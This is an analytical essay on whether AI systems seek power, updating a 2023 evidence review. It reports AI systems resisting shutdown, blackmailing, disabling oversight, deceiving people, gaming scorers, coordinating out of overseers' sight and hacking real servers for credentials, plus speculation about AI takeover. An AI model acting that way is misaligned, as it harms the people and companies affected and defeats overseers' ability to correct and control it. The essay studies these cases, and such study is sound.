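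In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defended more of the thesis, treating power as the range of outcomes, and of probabilities for those outcomes, that an agent can bring about. If one option allows everything that another does and more, a random agent is more likely than not to choose it. If the option extends the agent's range in every direction, any agent that prefers some outcomes to others will almost certainly choose it, and would even accept a small risk to get it. Survival is usually such an option, on the idealised assumption that a surviving agent could always do nothing and get the same result as if it had died.

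Most real choices are harder to rank because each option gives up something. For example, an agent might have to choose between two kinds of influence over four possible outcomes. It can rule out one outcome and leave the other three equally likely, or raise one outcome's chance to 1/2 and leave the other three at 1/6 each.

An agent that is happy with every outcome except one should rule that one out, which makes success certain. Raising the chance of an outcome it likes would give it only a 5/6 chance of success. An agent that wants only one particular outcome should raise that outcome's chance, which gives it a 1/2 chance of success, while ruling out another outcome gives it only 1/3. Ranking the two options by power therefore can't predict both agents' choices. Tarsney proved that no complete ranking of options by power can predict the choices of random agents in every case.

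Instrumental convergence is more predictive when an agent has a good chance of near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near-certainty. Most agents would find this tempting unless their prospects were already very good or seeking power had serious drawbacks. Instrumental convergence may predict little in a world of many rivals, where seeking power is risky and nobody can dominate.

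Tarsney defended only this "grain of truth" in the thesis and gave no argument that the goals of real AI systems will be close to random. Tarsney also did not show that when one agent gains power, another loses it. For example, if several friends order a pizza and each would defer to anyone who suggested a topping, each of them has complete power over the order.

Hadshar's grade is therefore right for the claim that power is useful for many goals, but too high for the claim that some misaligned systems will seek power. In her defence, the second claim would be true if only a few misaligned systems sought power, and much of this criticism appeared after her review. But Turner and colleagues had published the most important limits of their theorem before then.

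### From seeking power to catastrophe

Even an agent that seeks power may not seek enough of it to cause a catastrophe. Thorstad points out that most people want money but few would rob a bank, and hardly anyone tries to rule the world. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about countries, which seek power without destroying every competitor, perhaps because they care at least a little about people elsewhere.

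A reader raised this issue when AI Impacts announced the review online, comparing AI systems with genetically engineered humans. The reader said that some of these humans would surely have different goals from everyone else and would seek power, but that it was highly questionable whether they would kill everyone else, even if they were smarter and better coordinated. The reader thought almost the whole argument for existential risk depended on this missing step.

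The reader, whom other participants called Matthew, was almost certainly Matthew Barnett, who has co-founded an AI start-up. Barnett made the same comparison in *Matthew Barnett's Shortform* in April 2024 and explained the reasoning in more detail. Barnett did not expect any single AI system to become strong enough to overthrow the world's governments by surprise. Instead, Barnett thought misaligned systems would seek legal rights, get jobs and trade with people, which could leave both sides better off.

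Hadshar replied that the review did not directly examine whether power-seeking would lead to existential catastrophe. She studied power-seeking because many arguments for existential risk depend on it, and she thought evidence on this narrower question was still worth gathering.

Another participant objected that genetically engineered humans would probably love other people and value their place in human society, whereas a misaligned AI system might not care whether humans survived. This is a serious weakness in the analogy. Barnett later answered that even misaligned AI systems will probably share human social and moral concepts. But a system can understand a moral concept without acting on it, so Barnett also needs evidence about what these systems would value.

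A third reply was that an existential catastrophe need not kill everyone, since a permanent dystopia would also count. One participant summarised Barnett's view as being that very powerful misaligned systems would end up with more than 99% of all resources, probably without violence. The participant thought many people concerned with the long-term future would still call this an existential catastrophe, though that depends on how much of humanity's potential would be lost if people kept only a tiny share.

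## Does the evidence since 2023 change the verdict?

Hadshar wrote in 2023 that there were no public empirical examples of misaligned power-seeking, but that is no longer true. In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI test broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, and gained passwords and control of servers that nobody had meant them to have. This incident raises the grade for observed power-seeking from weak to moderate. The other two grades change much less.

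### How recent papers use the review

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, quote Hadshar's conclusion that it is hard to be extremely confident either way about the risk. They cite reports on the Hugging Face break-in only as evidence that AI systems knowingly break rules in pursuit of reward. In effect, they treat the incident as specification gaming and rely on Hadshar's 2023 verdict for power-seeking.

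In *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, Fourie (2026) cites the review when discussing how people could lose control of AI systems that seek power and resources. Fourie writes that the OpenAI incident was not direct evidence of instrumental goals, the intermediate goals that Bostrom described, but cites only OpenAI's first announcement, from 21 July. The much more detailed reports that OpenAI and outside investigators published on 26 August suggest that the incident was such evidence.

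### Staged experiments and their critics

Before 2026, most of the new evidence came from staged experiments. Palisade Research gave language models a series of maths problems and told them midway to shut down. The models sometimes overwrote the shutdown command, even when their instructions explicitly forbade this. In a fictional scenario built by Anthropic, a model read in an email that an employee was having an affair and used this to blackmail them. In another experiment, researchers told models to achieve a goal such as more efficient public transport and added that "nothing else matters". When the models found that their developers wanted something different, some disabled an oversight mechanism.

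In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) argued that such research was not rigorous enough to support strong claims either way. They work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models. They compared the experiments with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and, on first seeing a swan, signed "water bird". Researchers excitedly collected such anecdotes until the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every exchange with another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had unknowingly prompted the right signs.

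Summerfield and colleagues argued that research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, had similar faults. They said it relied on anecdotes, lacked proper control conditions and described models in human terms without good reason. They also distinguished capability from propensity. If a model misbehaves after being told to pursue its goal at all costs, this shows that it can misbehave, but not that it tends to.

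This criticism is very damaging to the public transport experiment and less so to the shutdown test. In the shutdown test, the models were explicitly told not to interfere with the shutdown, so they probably weren't just confused about whether to finish the problems or stop. Still, a model that has learned to finish whatever it starts might behave the same way without seeking power in any broader sense. The blackmail is harder to interpret, because blackmail is common in stories and a model could be continuing such a story.

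Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) noted in *Scheming in the wild* that some of the researchers who developed and ran the tests accept these limits. Shaffer Shane and colleagues still thought the results pointed to a real problem, and looked for it outside the laboratory.

### Reports from users

Shaffer Shane and colleagues searched the social network X for posts with screenshots of, or shared links to, conversations with AI systems. In more than 183,000 transcripts, they found 698 "scheming-related" incidents between October 2025 and March 2026. None was catastrophic, but in some, coding agents got around safeguards against deleting files, and users lost important work.

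Monthly incidents rose 4.9-fold over the period, while posts discussing scheming rose only 1.7-fold, so growing interest in the subject can't easily explain the whole increase. Growing use of agents could explain it, because more agents will produce more incidents even if each one behaves no worse than before. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found the posts by searching for words connected with scheming, so the total can't be converted into a rate.

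The category is also broad enough that a single action against a user's wishes could qualify even if the system hid nothing, and the total does not distinguish power-seeking from other behaviour. The study mainly shows that people encounter misaligned behaviour in ordinary use, often with real but limited harm. Hadshar's 2023 call for real-world examples had produced almost no such cases.

### A test that reached real people

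In July 2026, a year after the paper on apes, AISI staff ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of those runs took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in 1 of its 35 runs.

In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but said it had never seen such clear autonomy and deception in the real world without specific prompting.

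The conditions were permissive, since AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, switched off the developers' misuse filters and not explicitly told the agent not to deceive people. Some prompts also contained errors that led the agent to believe it could not succeed without going beyond the task. These errors can't fully explain the misbehaviour, because agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed. It is unclear how far the agent believed the people it was deceiving were real.

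I count this as strong evidence of deception but only partial evidence of power-seeking. The agent tried to get other people's computers to run its code, which is a form of power, but most of the 19 actions were part of one sustained effort by a single agent.

### The Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. Each agent received a program with a known flaw and had to use it to retrieve a hidden piece of data. OpenAI meant the agents to work alone and without internet access. Agents that got stuck discovered, while looking for ways to cheat, that they could leave messages for one another.

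METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes roughly 1,200 agents that exchanged over 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. Two staff members from METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated at OpenAI's offices with a researcher from Redwood Research. About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and took full control of at least one. They also obtained credentials and some private data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that agents later gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

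The agents were mostly not trying to steal answers. They had already worked out how to produce the hidden data for any task, but they believed an automated scorer would check how they got it. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so they could have cheated successfully days earlier.

METR used AI models to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. An agent could have several motives:

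| Motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| A broader interest in shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Helping other agents or strengthening the group | 21 |

The third row matters most here because credentials and control of servers are useful for many aims, which is what Hadshar meant by power. OpenAI likewise found that some agents stopped thinking about their own tasks and began to pursue access and credentials that might be useful to the group.

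For most agents, though, this was a means to passing a test. According to METR's analysis, about 60% of the agents were mainly trying to understand the scorer, and about 30% were mainly trying to find solutions or other agents' records. Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* describes an agent that pursued a benchmark too aggressively. A reader of one investigator's account suggested that "rogue agency" might be the wrong description for a system trying very hard to complete its task.

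That reader may well be right, but the agents could still have been seeking power. Bostrom's thesis also covers agents with harmless final goals, and Hadshar's definition depends on whether the designers intended the behaviour and whether flawed objectives caused it. The agents had instructions to use only the specified flaw. METR found no agent that concluded attacking Hugging Face was part of its task, and several agents wrote that it was not.

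The objectives were also a problem, because training had sometimes rewarded agents for exceeding their permitted limits, according to OpenAI's technical report. One agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original, but it gained access to the original, copied it and received a reward. Attempts to probe beyond the permitted environment became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model in the attack.

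This leaves some doubt about why the agents sought access. They may have worked out that it would be useful, as the theory of instrumental convergence predicts, or they may have repeated a habit that training had rewarded. Some agents wrote that general capabilities would help the group, which gives some support to the first explanation. The increase during training supports the second. The difference matters because developers could probably remove a habit by correcting the rewards, but a capable planner might rediscover the strategy in a new situation.

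Some agents' behavior fits the theory less neatly. Survival is a standard example of an instrumental goal, yet these agents agreed to experiments likely to end their own runs in order to give the others information. Many of them believed they had already lost their chance of passing or had little time left. They apparently valued survival only while it could still help them succeed.

### How much weight can one incident bear?

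OpenAI's technical report calls this an "outlier scenario", and there is good reason to be careful with it, because the test was about hacking and OpenAI had not applied the safeguards it uses for customers. OpenAI later found that the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure in the same test could fall more than 100-fold with the instructions and software used in ChatGPT. That is reassuring about ChatGPT, but less so about AI companies' internal work, where Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta models also hacked real systems during testing.

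It is safer to treat the attack by 700 agents as a single incident than as 700 separate pieces of evidence. About 95% of the attackers were copies of the same internal research model, and they influenced one another. Over 90% of the 533 agents already using the message board joined the attack. One agent had decided that it should not do unauthorised harm, but went ahead after another agent wrote "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. This resembles the problem Terrace identified, except that here other agents did the prompting.

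METR's account of the motives is also uncertain. The investigators had six days and far more text than they could read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it. About 5% of the attacking agents had run on the same model, and METR could not rule out that its analysis was misleading. But the break-in itself is well established. Hugging Face announced it on 16 July, four days before OpenAI connected the break-in to its own agents.

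The usual objections to staged experiments are much weaker here, because nobody designed the situation to produce misbehaviour and, as far as METR could tell, nobody had built the main model to demonstrate it. The evidence also includes some of the comparisons that Summerfield and colleagues wanted. OpenAI's models had never solved 22% of the tasks (198 of 898), but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents were also more likely to take part the longer they worked. Impossible tasks and long working times therefore seem to be important causes, and both also occur outside laboratories.

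Krakovna's explanation for the lack of examples of power-seeking was that the systems of 2023 were not goal-directed enough. The effect of persistence also fits this explanation, since the first clear example came from a model that OpenAI described as highly persistent.

### The three grades in 2026

The table applies the four tests from Hadshar's discussion to the newer evidence.

| Finding | Deployed? | Action or words? | A goal of its own? | Harm? |
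|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown test | No | Action | Perhaps, or a habit of finishing tasks | No |
| Blackmail scenario | No | Action in a fictional setting | Imitation could explain it | No |
| User reports on X | Yes | Both | Often unclear | Yes, limited |
| AISI incident | No, but it reached real people | Action | It pursued its task by unsanctioned means | None found |
| Hugging Face break-in | No, but it reached real companies | Action | Passing the test, and for some agents helping the group | Yes |

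The grade for *power-seeking* rises from weak to moderate. The Hugging Face break-in falls short only on deployment, though its victims were real. Hadshar's version of the claim needs only a few clear examples. The grade should not go higher yet, because there is only one clear case, compared with dozens for specification gaming. No case so far has caused anything close to the damage that Carlsmith's version requires.

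This evidence also doesn't depend on whether AI systems' goals resemble random ones, since it concerns what trained systems did. However, it gives little support to the further claim that AI systems will seek power over people, because the agents took control of computers rather than people. When one agent proposed emailing a dataset's owner to ask for access, another vetoed the idea as social engineering, and the first obeyed.

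The evidence for specification gaming was already strong and remains so, but one of Hadshar's doubts is now weaker. She was unsure whether a flawed objective could be subtle enough to escape notice and still lead to drastic behaviour. An OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in July did not realise what it meant. OpenAI's account of the incident includes a picture of the CoastRunners boat, a case from ten years earlier that did far less harm.

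The evidence for *goal misgeneralization* is still weak, though there is now a serious candidate for a harmful case outside a toy environment, which Hadshar could not find. OpenAI believes that the unauthorised communication began when agents generalised from training in which they were allowed to work together. But unauthorised communication also increased during training itself, so the agents may have learned that it was rewarded. METR did not investigate how the behaviour arose. To establish goal misgeneralization, someone would need to show that agents cooperated even where cooperation had never been rewarded.

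### Why people still disagree

People who accept the same facts draw very different conclusions from them. Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, wrote in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way" from the cheating known six months earlier to a full AI takeover. Cotra thought that within another six months agents would probably be able to keep a hidden presence inside an AI company, and that this could grow into control of the company.

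The speed of the change is a good reason for concern, but the percentage is hard to defend because nobody knows how much distance remains. Cotra also conceded that the agents were not trying very hard to be sneaky. They worked hard to fool the automated scorer, but METR found only rare and weak signs of intent to deceive humans.

A 2024 Forecasting Research Institute study, co-written by Hadshar, suggests that evidence of this kind may not bring the two sides together quickly. Its 22 participants disagreed about AI, and long discussions barely changed either group's estimates. Afterwards, one group still put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at about 20%, and the other put it at about 0.12%. One of the most promising near-term questions for narrowing the gap was whether evaluators such as METR would find, before 2030, that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid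 shutdown.

The Hugging Face agents acquired resources, but neither METR nor OpenAI described the incident as self-copying or resistance to shutdown. A sceptic from the study could therefore accept everything in the reports and change their estimate only a little.

Hadshar has since turned to a related danger, that people will use AI to concentrate power for themselves. That could happen even if every AI system did what its owners wanted, so none of the three grades directly applies to it.
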